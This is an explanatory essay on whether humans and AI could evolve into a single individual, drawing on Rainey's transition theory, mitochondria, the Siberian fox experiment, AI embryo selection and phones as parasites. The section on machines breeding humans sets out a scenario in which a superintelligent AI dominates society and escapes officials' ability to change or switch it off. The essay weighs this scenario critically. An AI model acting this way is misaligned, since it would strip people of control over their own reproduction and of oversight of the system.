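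Transmissible cancers are an exceptional case in which a new evolving population started inside an existing organism, though as a parasite. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have escaped the body in which they arose and now spread between animals as separate lineages. Nobody has observed the equivalent with a tool. These cancers refute the objection that something people made could never become more than their product, but they began as living cells that already copied themselves, unlike software on a company's servers.

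The article describes three routes by which humans and AI might become a unit.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human–AI unit reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared AI that persists and changes what succeeds in human life | No | No |
| AI lineages that copy themselves and form partnerships with people | Yes | It could, if the partners became reliably coupled |
| AI that children inherit from their parents | Only when people copy it | Yes |

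Rainey places today's large language models on the shared route, the only one that produces no new individual. Companies retrain and update the models, so improvements accumulate, but the models have no offspring. He likens this to the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory of the inheritance of acquired characteristics. A shared AI could alter the conditions in which humans evolve, but in his account it stays largely outside "the domain of full Darwinian individuality".

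He describes a borderline case in which institutions allowed people to reproduce only together with a particular AI. Human reproduction would then depend on the AI's survival, even though the AI had no descendants. Self-copying AI would come closer to the ancient partnership of microbes, but its prospects depend on who controls the selection of AI systems. He still considers the inherited device of 2023 the clearest candidate.

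The later article is more guarded than the 2023 one, which called such transitions "imminently realizable". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the later article is meant to clarify how to recognise a merger and does not predict one. The institute planned to discuss the subject at a workshop in Plön in November 2026.

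### The fate of the mitochondrion

Rainey sees no reason to expect that humans would be in charge if they merged with AI. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* he points out that the parts of every known higher-level individual have lost autonomy. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most body cells no longer give rise to new bodies. Selection on the merged entity would favour whichever partner was best placed to coordinate it, regardless of which had made the other. Humans could become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria.

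Mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in animal and plant cells, descend from a free-living bacterium that came to live inside another microbe, an archaeon, more than a billion years ago. The archaeon's lineage gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's DNA. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 of those encode proteins. *Buchnera*, the bacterium that lives in aphids, has kept more than ten times as many genes as a human mitochondrion.

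The mitochondrion still needs over a thousand different proteins. Some of its lost genes disappeared because the cell made them unnecessary, while others moved to the nucleus. The cell now uses nuclear genes to make nearly all of these proteins, which the mitochondrion then imports. A mitochondrion therefore cannot live outside the cell, because the nucleus holds the instructions for building most of it.

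Biologists disagree about how to describe the relationship between a host and the bacteria living inside it. The traditional account holds that both sides benefited, with the bacterium gaining shelter and food and the host gaining energy. Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon challenged this in a 2017 paper subtitled "The feeling is not mutual", arguing that hosts may simply exploit their bacteria. The first encounter may have been an attack by either side, so it doesn't settle the question. In C C's excerpts, Rainey and Hochberg describe the early relationship as loose, opportunistic and possibly antagonistic.

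The disagreement is partly about what counts as a benefit. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion did very well by number of descendants, since its lineage now lives in almost every animal, plant and fungus, but it lost nearly all its independence. No experiment can compare how well mitochondria do inside and outside the cell, because they can no longer live outside it. If humans went the same way, a large and growing population would not be evidence that the arrangement was good for people.

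According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable organisation. But the stability of the whole tells us little about the lives of its parts, and humans, unlike bacteria, have plans and friendships to lose. In 2023, Rainey described a different future, in which humans became like the sterile workers of a hive, as "truly horrific" from the standpoint of people living now.

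The comparison with mitochondria is weakest on heredity. The nucleus controls the mitochondrion partly by holding the genes that build it. Rainey and Hochberg assign reproduction to the humans, so human cells would still carry the genes for making humans. An AI could not take over the gene for a blood protein and supply the protein, as the nucleus does for mitochondrial proteins. If an AI took over a task such as navigation, selection might stop maintaining the human ability, but that would be more like *Buchnera* losing genes it no longer used than like mitochondrial genes moving to the nucleus.

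Even an essential part can become dispensable. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts, lost its mitochondria completely after acquiring another way to do the one job it still needed them for. People in the mitochondria's position would be safe only while the rest of the system had no substitute for them.

### Two families and one supplier

Rainey's mechanism depends on children inheriting a particular AI. Most children instead get the current model from a company, as their friends do.

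Suppose Garcia and Novak each have an assistant that has adapted to them over many years. Garcia's has become good at arranging childcare and evenings with friends, and Garcia has three children. Novak's has learned to fill every evening with entertainment, and Novak has one child. Under Rainey's law, each child receives a copy of the parent's assistant. The share of Garcia-type assistants therefore rises from half in the parents' generation to three-quarters in the children's. If the same family sizes recur, nine of the ten grandchildren will have one. The type that leads to larger families spreads without any engineer intending it.

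Now suppose that all four children receive the same new model from the same supplier. The two assistants affected family size just as much as before, but the difference between them is not passed on to the next generation of assistants. Selection on the pair therefore fails, even though the parents showed both variation and differential fitness.

Rainey's partial reply is that a child's new device will probably still carry the parents' applications and subscriptions. Some inheritance therefore exists without a law. But weak inheritance limits how far a type of assistant can spread, as well as how fast. Suppose one child in five inherits the parent's type and the rest are equally likely to get either type. The Garcia type rises from 50% to 55% among the children and then levels off at about 56%, because the random allocation undoes each generation's gain.

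What an assistant has learned about its user varies much more between households than applications and subscriptions do, but it is the part a child has least reason to want. A child who inherited it at ten and became a parent at thirty would have to preserve it through twenty years of upgrades to pass it on.

A law could require parents to pass the family's copy of a model to their children, but it would face the same difficulty that led Rainey to dismiss engineered human groups. Parents could benefit a child by breaking the law and providing the newest model instead. The law would need constant enforcement until the inherited copies became more valuable than anything a supplier could offer. A religious community might do this voluntarily by training its own model and giving it to every child. But all its families would then share one model, so selection could act only between communities.

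With exact copying, a family's software would also be only loosely tied to its genes. A child gets half of each parent's genes but would get all of one parent's software if only that parent passed it on. With random mating, the association between a particular gene and an assistant would halve each generation unless selection restored it, leaving about 3% after five generations. Mitochondria and nuclear genes go through the same reshuffling in sexual species and have still evolved to work together, so this doesn't defeat the argument, but they have had far longer to do it than any software product.

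Humans could still evolve in response to an AI that everyone shared, as they can to any lasting feature of the environment. If people with a certain inherited temperament had more children in a world full of AI, that temperament would become more common. This change would not involve humans and AI merging into one individual, and the argument for it is closer to Brooks's argument about everyday use of AI.

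### Companies that leave descendants

Rainey's best reply to the problem of the common supplier may be to consider firms instead of families. Companies vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that AI could change this. If a company's routines, training methods, accumulated knowledge and decision rules were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system elsewhere, hire people there and have a second company much like the first. Market competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that left the most faithful copies.

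Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops the example in a short preliminary analysis. Most organisations do not replicate today because training people and transferring a structure cost too much. Replication would be much cheaper with AI agents that learn from their human colleagues and can be copied along with what they know. A firm that could not earn enough to copy itself would leave no descendants. Competition might favour a tighter division of labour that left both workers and agents less able to function outside the firm.

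This is more plausible than the family device, since it requires no new law and the copying pays for itself. Franchises already work in a similar way, using manuals and training courses. But the people in a daughter company, like the giant tubeworm's bacteria, are new recruits who need not be descended from those in the parent company. A company lineage could evolve to depend on human workers and to control them closely while the human population outside it went on reproducing as before.

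Firms could affect human heredity if they influenced which employees had children. For example, they could hire from established company families or make parenthood easier for compliant staff. Neither Rainey nor Schönfeldt describes such a mechanism.

### Whether societies have already become individuals

Some researchers think that a human transition began long before AI. In the same journal issue as Rainey's first article, Carmel and colleagues describe a proposal that the new individual was a closed group of early humans together with its culture, and emerged more than half a million years ago. In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) puts the change much later. He compared the development of the largest society of each period over the past 12,000 years with the evolution of multicellular bodies and insect colonies.

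The largest societies have grown about ten-million-fold, from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherers had perhaps two to four distinct roles, the first Mesopotamian cities had more than ten, and a current American government list has 5,412 occupations. Carmel also considers inseparability, which means that members cannot survive and reproduce entirely apart from the society. A few members of a foraging band could leave and start another, but he argues that almost nobody has been able to do this since the first cities.

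In early multicellular bodies and insect colonies, the first division of labour is between members that reproduce and members that do not. Human societies have thousands of occupations but no reproductive caste. Carmel replies that cultural transitions can happen through changes in behaviour, without requiring some people to out-reproduce others. That may answer the objection, but we would then have no reason to expect human bodies to change.

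Another objection, from *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, is that mutual dependence does not make a society able to reproduce. Carmel acknowledges that each of his three trends could have other causes, and he further predicts that as societies become more complex, they should regulate their members more, meet more of their basic needs, win more legal conflicts against individuals, and better protect their population size from the climate. A prosperous state with a large civil service could do all four without being an organism, so these predictions would not distinguish his hypothesis from a more ordinary one.

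In the same issue, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea published *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*. One reason is that human groups overlap. A cell belongs to one body, but a person can belong to a firm, a church and a nation whose memberships only partly coincide. Another is that societies succeed mainly by lasting and growing, whereas the complex adaptations of bodies come from selection on reproduction. McShea also notes that human specialisation is mostly behavioural and mostly reversible, so an accountant can retrain as a nurse even though a muscle cell cannot become a nerve cell.

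His remaining reason is that he finds little evidence of humans becoming simpler, as members tend to do when a higher-level individual evolves. Cells in animal bodies, for example, have fewer internal parts than many free-living single cells. McShea was writing about societies, not pairs of people and machines, but his reasons apply with some force to AI. People use several competing systems, change them at will and can usually take up another line of work. Simplification would also be the clearest sign to look for if humans were becoming like mitochondria.

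### Close coupling without a new individual

A person could depend on an AI constantly without the two forming one individual. Shi (2026) makes this point about minds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. A navigation system may be indispensable to a driver and still be an external aid. Shi describes five levels of integration, from occasional tool use to person and machine jointly maintaining and revising a shared understanding of events. Current systems reach the middle levels in some settings, but nobody has demonstrated the highest.

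Shi suggests how researchers could test for a merger. A person's changing recollection of an event would have to alter the machine's record, and the machine's retrieval would have to reorganise what the person later remembered or inferred. The shared content would also have to last between sessions and affect different activities, such as planning and conversation. Performing badly when the service goes down would show only that the user depends on it.

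Shi presents this as an addition to Rainey and Hochberg's theory, not a refutation. A unit can evolve as an individual without thinking as one, and two minds could become closely integrated without having joint offspring. Whether humans and AI share a mind is therefore not evidence for or against an evolutionary merger. This makes phone habits and daily reliance on chatbots weaker early signs of such a merger.

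Hochberg has since co-written a cautious paper on the question, *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026). He and his co-authors liken the present mutual adjustment of people and AI to Lamarckian evolution. They think it could become Darwinian if AI gained real agency and evolved autonomously. Even then, they write, a stable higher-level individual would need some way to align the partners' interests and suppress conflict between them. Without it, the result could be harmful dependence or a loss of autonomy, without a new individual forming.

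### What a merger would require of human bodies

For humans to evolve into the lesser part of such a unit, the AI would also have to benefit from human bodies. Rainey and Hochberg list reproduction, energy and physical action as the human contribution. Data centres run on electricity, which people supply by building and operating power stations rather than with their bodies. Human reproduction helps an AI only while it needs more humans. Physical work is the most substantial contribution, and it lasts until machines can do it more cheaply.

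Genetic differences between people would also have to matter. The most likely trait in Rainey's examples is a tendency to follow an AI's recommendations. Under the inherited-device law, following good advice about health or partners might increase the number of surviving children, who would inherit the software that gave the advice along with the genes. In a company, the same tendency might lead to a better job but not to more children. With a common supplier, an update could change the advice, and a tendency that helped under one model might be a handicap under the next.

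The scaffold would also have to last. Rogers and McConnell's 35 cycles took 70 days, but 35 human generations would take roughly a thousand years. Governments would have to keep the device law in force until the pairs could stay together without it.

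## The case that machines would breed humans

People changed dogs without merging with them, by deciding which ones had puppies. An AI that controlled human reproduction could change humans the same way, much faster than natural selection would. Breeding experiments on animals support the claim about speed. It is harder to explain how an AI would gain control over who has children, because people still make almost all of those decisions.

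### Bred dogs and pampered dogs

The 2025 forum essay that cast people as the wolves begins with a superintelligent AI that already dominates society and has some use for humans. Such a system might breed people for obedience, calmness, or bodies that need less food and resist disease. It might also breed separate castes for mathematics or pattern recognition, as people bred some dogs for sight and others for smell. In the essay's scenario, the AI would start gently, by encouraging certain couples to have children and offering genetic changes as protection against disease. It would replace ordinary reproduction only later. The people it bred might suffer less than we do and might be unable to see anything wrong with their situation.

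A breeder can change a population much faster than natural selection can. Suppose a tenth of the population has a docile temperament, that children always take after their parents, and that docile people have 1% more children than others. Docility would take about 220 generations to reach half the population. If a breeder let docile people have three times as many children as everyone else, it would take two generations. Real inheritance is less exact, so both processes would be slower. A breeder can also favour a trait that makes no difference to survival, and can keep favouring it for as long as the breeder stays in control.

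Jones uses some of the same animals to ask instead whether people would accept from AI a life like that of his two dogs, which eat well, get good healthcare and do no work. Such a life would include automatic grocery orders and sensors that catch an illness before its symptoms appear. People living like cats would be free to refuse the help, while those living like fish would stay healthy only as long as the whole engineered tank kept working. He proposes "re-wilding", in which people take back choices they had handed over, even if they then choose badly.

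That remedy makes sense only because Jones means comfort and dependence, which one generation could adopt and the next could give up. Only the essay is about inherited change, which comfort would cause only if it affected which people had children.

### Forty years of breeding foxes

The best-known evidence on how fast a breeder can change temperament comes from an experiment at a fox farm near Novosibirsk in Siberia. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began it in 1959. He suspected that people had domesticated animals mainly by breeding the tame ones, and that floppy ears, patchy coats and other common domestic features had followed as side effects. His colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and continued it after he died in 1985.

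Trut (1999) describes the method in *Early Canid Domestication*. The team started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes reached sexual maturity at seven or eight months, the team sorted them into classes. The lowest class fled or bit, the middle class put up with petting, and the top class wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the team added an "elite" class for animals that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do.

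The team chose which foxes to breed solely by tameness. In later years, no more than about 5% of males and 20% of females became parents. The foxes received no training and had only brief contact with people, so that any change would reflect heredity. To separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, the team also swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos. They concluded that genetic differences accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

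The sixth-generation figure in the table below comes from Trut's later account in Scientific American, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. The last column shows how long the same number of human generations would take at 28 years each.

| Generations of selection | Share of foxes in the elite class | Equivalent time for humans |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | About 170 years |
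| 10 | 18% | About 280 years |
| 20 | 35% | About 560 years |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% | About 840 to 980 years |

Foxes can breed every year, so the table covers about four decades. An AI breeding people would have to maintain its policy for centuries, unless it could shorten the human generation in a laboratory.

The selection rule would be as hard to copy as the timetable. Foxes have litters, so a farm can discard most of each generation and still keep its numbers up. If only 20% of women and 5% of men became parents, each mother would need about ten children, and each father about forty, to keep the population from shrinking. A milder rule would be more practical but slower. Artificial wombs would remove the limit on how many children each mother could have, which may be why the essay includes them.

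### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders of the Russian fox experiment to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. The island's foxes were unusually friendly, and experts of the time associated docility with having more pups. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of maternally inherited DNA from 24 of the experimental foxes, which traced all of them to Canadian stock. Popular accounts, however, often claim that the experiment turned wild animals into pets within ten generations, and *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) also describes the founders as effectively wild.

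Belyaev therefore chose the calmest foxes from a population that farmers had already partly tamed. The genes for friendliness were there at the start, and his selection brought them together. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the tame and aggressive lines, draws the same conclusion from how quickly the foxes changed in the first ten generations. Belyaev also tried river otters caught in the wild, but few bred in captivity and he gave up.

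This criticism weakens the story about dogs more than the argument about people. A machine that bred humans could choose from billions of people, many of them already mild-mannered, and begin with the calmest, as Belyaev did.

Biologists also dispute the side effects of selecting for tameness. The supposed combination of floppy ears, curly tails, pale patches, short faces and small brains is called the "domestication syndrome". Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on it and found that no single trait appeared in all ten lists. Curled tails appeared in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but ears that were slow to stand up were almost equally rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. Several of the traits had appeared in foxes in Canada before anyone in Siberia selected for tameness. Both fox populations were also small enough for traits to become common by chance.

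Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* that these criteria were too strict and excluded features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the comparisons behind such claims used the wrong wild relatives. They argued that tameness is the one trait common to all domestic animals, because it is part of what "domesticated" means. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that the syndrome exists but attributes it to the way captivity disturbs competition for mates.

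None of this casts doubt on the change in the foxes' behaviour. A breeder who selected people for docility for long enough would probably get more docile people. But the foxes are a poor guide to whether people's faces or brains would also change, so a biologist could not reliably detect such a programme from the shape of people's skulls.

### Taming without a breeder

Some anthropologists think humans have already gone through something like domestication, with nobody directing it. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, selection within our own species made people less violent. Richard Wrangham, an anthropologist at Harvard, distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to provocation, from proactive aggression, which is planned. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Wrangham (2019) argues that reactive aggression has declined over roughly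 the past 300,000 years, but leaves open whether proactive aggression changed with it.

His anatomical evidence comes from skulls found at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. They are about 315,000 years old and have shorter faces, smaller teeth and lighter brow ridges than those of earlier human species, much as domestic animals differ from wild ones. He also cites the rarity of aggressive conflict within human groups, which is between a hundred and a thousand times less frequent than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

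Wrangham reviews nine possible causes and favours the killing of violent men by others in their group. In most primate groups that contain several males, the best fighter dominates the others and fathers the most offspring. Once people had language, weaker men could agree in secret to kill a bully, and even the strongest man was vulnerable while asleep. If a violent temper was partly heritable, and men who had it died before fathering many children, each generation would be slightly calmer than the last.

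The killers in this account wanted to get rid of a particular man, not to change the temperament of their descendants. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* notes that "self-domestication" is strictly a misnomer for this reason, since no one was selecting on purpose. Other biologists leave intention out of the definition. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* would count any organism that evolves in response to human activity, including birds that have inherited a calmer reaction to city life. A possible early case is in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, which used photographs from the public to show that urban raccoons have shorter snouts than rural ones, though photographs cannot show whether the difference is inherited.

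The hypothesis has serious critics. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, argue that humans resemble other highly social mammals more than livestock, and that our ancestors evolved better control over their emotions, so that a person can hold back anger or summon it as the situation demands. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, is sympathetic to self-domestication but doubts the proposed causes. Nobody can date the origin of language with confidence, Neanderthals may have had it while remaining heavy-browed, and human faces kept getting lighter long after everyone could talk. McCall thinks changes in population density, which affect how fiercely men compete for partners, explain the pattern better. Wrangham also cites Belyaev's fox work as evidence that selection for docility produces the skeletal changes,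 but if Lord and colleagues are right in the dispute over the foxes, a short face is weak evidence of a gentle temper.

Whether the hypothesis describes human history is unsettled, but its mechanism is sound. The wolves that lingered near human camps probably illustrate it better than our own ancestors do. An AI could tame people in the same way without planning to breed them. Automated systems might, for example, decide who gets parole, credit and housing, and treat defiance as a risk. If the penalties led defiant people to have fewer children, and if defiance was partly heritable, the population would slowly become more compliant.

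The human case also poses a problem for the breeding view, because the men who prospered under Wrangham's mechanism were the ones who could conspire to kill a tyrant. Selection against hot tempers left people calm and cooperative but still capable of organised revolt, which makes them poor servants. A machine breeding humans for obedience would have to select for that specifically. Charles Darwin, whom Shilton and colleagues quote, wrote that man differs from domestic animals because "his breeding has never long been controlled", and that no masters had subjugated a group so thoroughly that they preserved the individuals most useful to them.

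### Choosing embryos by computer

AI now has a small part in human reproduction through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Staff fertilise eggs in a laboratory, grow the embryos for five or six days and transfer one to the womb. When there are several embryos, embryologists traditionally choose which to transfer first by appearance, and they often disagree. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each chose an embryo in 100 cases. All ten agreed in only half of the cases.

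Several companies sell software that scores embryos from images. In retrospective tests, it tends to do slightly better than people. For example, *Evaluating the concordance between AI-based and conventional embryo selection* reports that a model identified the successful embryo in 70.1% of 1,681 pairs, where guessing would have been right about half the time. Twenty embryologists scored between 64.2% and 68.9%.

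Randomised trials are a better test, and their results are mixed. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that assigned 1,066 patients at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe either to an AI system called iDAScore or to standard assessment by embryologists. The trial aimed to show that using the AI lowered the pregnancy rate by at most five percentage points. Pregnancy rates were 46.5% with the AI and 48.2% without it, and the range of uncertainty ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better, so the trial could not rule out a meaningful loss. Live birth rates were 39.8% with the AI and 43.5% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. The AI was clearly faster, taking about 21 seconds per assessment instead of 208.

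A second trial, LOTUS, tested a different system at seven American clinics. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* reports pregnancy rates of 72.9% with the AI and 68.0% without it, which met the trial's standard for showing that the AI was no worse. Dirican's review of June 2026 counts only the Illingworth trial as published, so the LOTUS result deserves less weight for now.

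The order in which embryos are transferred can decide which child is born. Dirican rightly argues that ranking cannot change a patient's total chance of a baby if she eventually receives every viable embryo. But a couple with four good embryos who want one child will stop after the first success and may never use the rest. Software that ranks embryos therefore selects among possible people. Its influence was modest in the Illingworth trial, where the AI and the standard method picked the same embryo for 65.8% of the patients in the AI group.

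People set the criterion at every stage. Vitrolife, which developed iDAScore and employed several of the trial's authors, trained it to predict pregnancy. Clinics decide whether to buy such a system, and embryologists can overrule it. Patients want the outcome that the software predicts. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* concludes that AI should remain a support tool and not make the decision on its own.

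A deep-learning model learns for itself which features of an embryo to use, and those features could be linked to traits that no one meant to select. Manual grading carries the same risk. In the Illingworth trial, boys made up 58.6% of the babies in the standard group and 53.5% in the AI group. The gap between the groups could be chance, but about 51% of babies in the general population are boys, and choosing fast-growing embryos may favour males. A machine could unintentionally shift the makeup of a generation in this way, but favouring embryos that implant well would not make people more useful to computers.

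### Scores for disease, height and intelligence

A breeder interested in temperament or skill would need to look at an embryo's genes. Polygenic screening adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to estimate traits such as diabetes risk or adult height. The first child known to have been screened this way as an embryo was born in 2020, and American companies including Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight now sell the service. There is no reliable public count of users, but they are a small minority of IVF patients.

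The expected gain from choosing one embryo is limited. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues calculated that picking the top-scoring embryo would add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points compared with picking at random. Going from five embryos to ten raises the expected gain by only about a third, because the best of ten is usually not much better than the best of five. More accurate scores would help more than extra embryos would. By 2024 the company Heliospect was telling prospective customers to expect more than six additional IQ points.

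That confidence in the scores is disputed. They work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the volunteers in the underlying studies, who were mostly European. The embryos in a clinic are siblings, and the scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because they pick up some effects of family background. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against offering the test as a clinical service.

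Software calculates the embryos' scores, but people decide what counts as a good score. A company chooses which traits to report and, if it offers an overall health ranking, how much weight to give a risk of schizophrenia relative to a risk of heart disease. States can restrict which traits are tested. British clinics, for instance, may test embryos only for conditions that the fertility regulator has approved. Parents make the final choice within these limits.

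Embryo selection reaches few families because it requires IVF, which accounted for about 2.6% of births in the United States and 3.1% in the United Kingdom in 2023, and for less than 1% worldwide. If every American IVF patient had chosen the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, and each child had gained 2.5 points as a result, the average IQ of American babies born that year would have risen by less than a tenth of a point. Parents also want different traits, so their choices would partly cancel out.

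### Editing embryos

Gene editing could in principle do more, because it is not limited to the variants that two parents carry. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, twin girls he had tried to make resistant to HIV. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have announced plans to research embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30 million and says it aims to prevent inherited disease.

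At least 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly renewed a 2015 spending-law clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of this. In May 2025, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

Biology also makes it hard to produce obedient people. Editing can correct a single faulty gene, but temperament depends on a very large number of variants, each with a tiny effect, and many also influence other traits. Founders and investors set the goals of these companies, and legislatures decide whether to allow them. AI can help design the editing tools, as it helps with other laboratory work.

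### From tool to breeder

Belyaev controlled every mating on his farm, so a fox that failed his test could not have pups. People who dislike a clinic's criteria can usually have children without it. This is the largest difference between present technology and breeding by machines, and better software would not reduce it. Before machines could breed humans, laboratory reproduction would have to become the normal way to have children, through convenience, infertility or compulsion.

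Governments have used force before to control who has children. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, often because officials had judged them "feeble-minded". A future state could have an AI apply such laws, and the AI might do so far more thoroughly than any board of officials. The AI would replace the state as the breeder only if officials could no longer change the rules or switch it off, or if they no longer understood what it was selecting for.

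Machines could also breed humans without force. Suppose most prospective parents conceived in laboratories and asked an AI assistant which embryo to choose, and most of them took its advice. Parents' own preferences vary, but a few widely used assistants could steer millions of families towards the same traits. If the default ranking slightly favoured an easy-going temperament, perhaps because parents of placid babies gave the service better reviews, that preference could persist for generations without anyone having chosen it. Assistants might also influence who meets whom, as dating systems already do.

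Even this would not be enough to turn people into symbionts. The favoured traits would have to help the systems last or spread, whereas the easy-going child in this example serves the parents' convenience. A feedback loop could favour such traits if people who readily accepted an AI's advice had children who inherited that readiness, and whose reliance on the system brought it more resources. The preference would also have to persist through many changes of model. People domesticate AI much faster than any AI could domesticate them, because several times a year developers choose which models to keep.

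An AI powerful enough to take full control of human reproduction would have little reason to breed people, because it could train them, edit their genes or build machines to do the same work centuries before breeding produced results.

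## The case that everyday AI use would change human biology only slightly

Human genes could change in response to AI even if nobody planned it. The wolves near human camps evolved because their surroundings affected which of them had pups, and AI is now part of people's surroundings. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?*, a 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, Rob Brooks explored what this kind of undirected selection might do. He thinks the genetic effects are many generations away and less urgent than AI's effects on people alive today.

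### What Brooks predicts

Brooks (2024), in *Smaller brains?*, an essay for general readers about the paper, writes that to an evolutionary biologist, the spread of AI into many applications looks more like microbes, plants and animals diversifying in an ecosystem. He rejects the usual picture of one AI confronting all of humanity. Living things evolve in response to their physical surroundings, other species and members of their own species, and AI could alter all three for humans.

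His first prediction is that people may evolve smaller brains, with less "stand-alone memory", if computers do more of the remembering. Smaller heads would make birth safer, and people could still do remarkable things as long as they had access to AI. Of his predictions, this is the closest to the strong claim, because people would inherit a weakness that machines made up for. But the change would happen only if people with smaller brains had more surviving children. Where caesarean sections are available, a large head is already much less dangerous at birth than it used to be.

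Second, if AI gets better at capturing attention by stoking anger and encouraging people to compare themselves with others, it could affect who lives, dies and has children. Brooks suggests that people might then evolve greater resistance to social media. This would make them less suited to serving AI, contrary to the strong claim, because hosts that evolve resistance to a parasite become less useful to it.

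The third prediction concerns "artificial intimacy", Brooks's term for technologies that imitate friendship and romance. People might become warier of anyone they meet through a screen, or they might feel less lonely without human company and become more solitary. Because the prediction allows for opposite outcomes, it will be hard to test. BroBible quotes Brooks as saying that AI friends and partners are "likely already affecting mating success", but provides no data.

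Brooks admits that such forecasts involve "the very strong possibility of being wrong", and his essay doesn't estimate the size of any effect. But he thinks genetic change over many generations could alter what it means to be human.

### Smartphones as parasites

Brooks developed the comparison with parasites in a 2025 article with Rachael Brown in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. Some philosophers regard a smartphone as part of its owner's mind, much as Butler regarded a notebook as part of its owner's memory. According to Downes (2025), Brown and Brooks instead regard the phone as a symbiotic partner. Its behaviour partly reflects the goals of the companies that made it and its apps, and it can do its user both good and harm.

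In an essay republished by ScienceAlert, Brown and Brooks compare phones to head lice, which live only on human blood, cause itching and provide no benefit in return. They argue that phones similarly take people's time, attention and personal information for the benefit of technology companies and advertisers.

The comparison to parasites describes exploitation well, but the beneficiaries are companies and their owners. Like Butler's engine driver, a phone user may be subordinate to other people rather than to a machine. Evolutionary biology also defines a parasite's harm to its host more narrowly, as lost survival or reproduction. Losing an hour of sleep every night to an app is harmful, but it exerts selection only if it affects how many children people have.

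Brown told the Australian National University that a host must be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. On coral reefs, for example, cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheat by biting off healthy mucus, and the larger fish respond by chasing them or leaving. Phone users are less able to protect themselves because the exploitation is often hidden and they rely on their phones for memory and navigation.

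Brown and Brooks, in *The six-legged smart phone*, conclude that individual choice can't reliably fix the relationship, because companies know so much more than their users. They recommend collective measures such as Australia's ban on under-age social media use, restrictions on addictive features, and limits on the collection and sale of personal data. A parliament can pass such laws within a year or two, whereas inherited resistance would take many generations to spread, and the apps that favoured it would probably have disappeared by then.

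### Parasitism in a simulated game

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) tried to define the relationship between a person and a chatbot mathematically. They describe a person who can learn things either directly from the world or from a chatbot, which takes less effort but is less reliable. The more the person uses the chatbot, the harder it becomes to deal with the world directly, so the person relies on the chatbot even more. The chatbot also learns about both the person and the world.

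They modelled this as a game with three players: a user, a machine and an environment. Each player is in one of two states. For example, the user has either good or poor knowledge of a task. In each round the user chooses how to prompt the machine, and learns by trial and error which choice gives the highest reward. Each player's next state is then drawn at random, using weights that set how strongly each player influences the others.

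Mutual information measures how much knowing one player's state reduces uncertainty about another's. It is one bit if each player has two equally common states and the players' states always match, and zero if their states are unrelated. Transfer entropy is directional. It measures how much one player's past helps predict another's next state, beyond what can be predicted from the other's own past.

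Hu-Bolz and Stovold call the machine a parasite when information flows mostly one way. In their example, mutual information between user and machine rose early, then fell as the machine learned enough to settle into a routine. Measured by transfer entropy, the user strongly influenced the machine but learned almost nothing from it. In another version, the machine strongly influenced the user but changed slowly. Mutual information stayed high, and they interpreted the pair as acting like a single unit.

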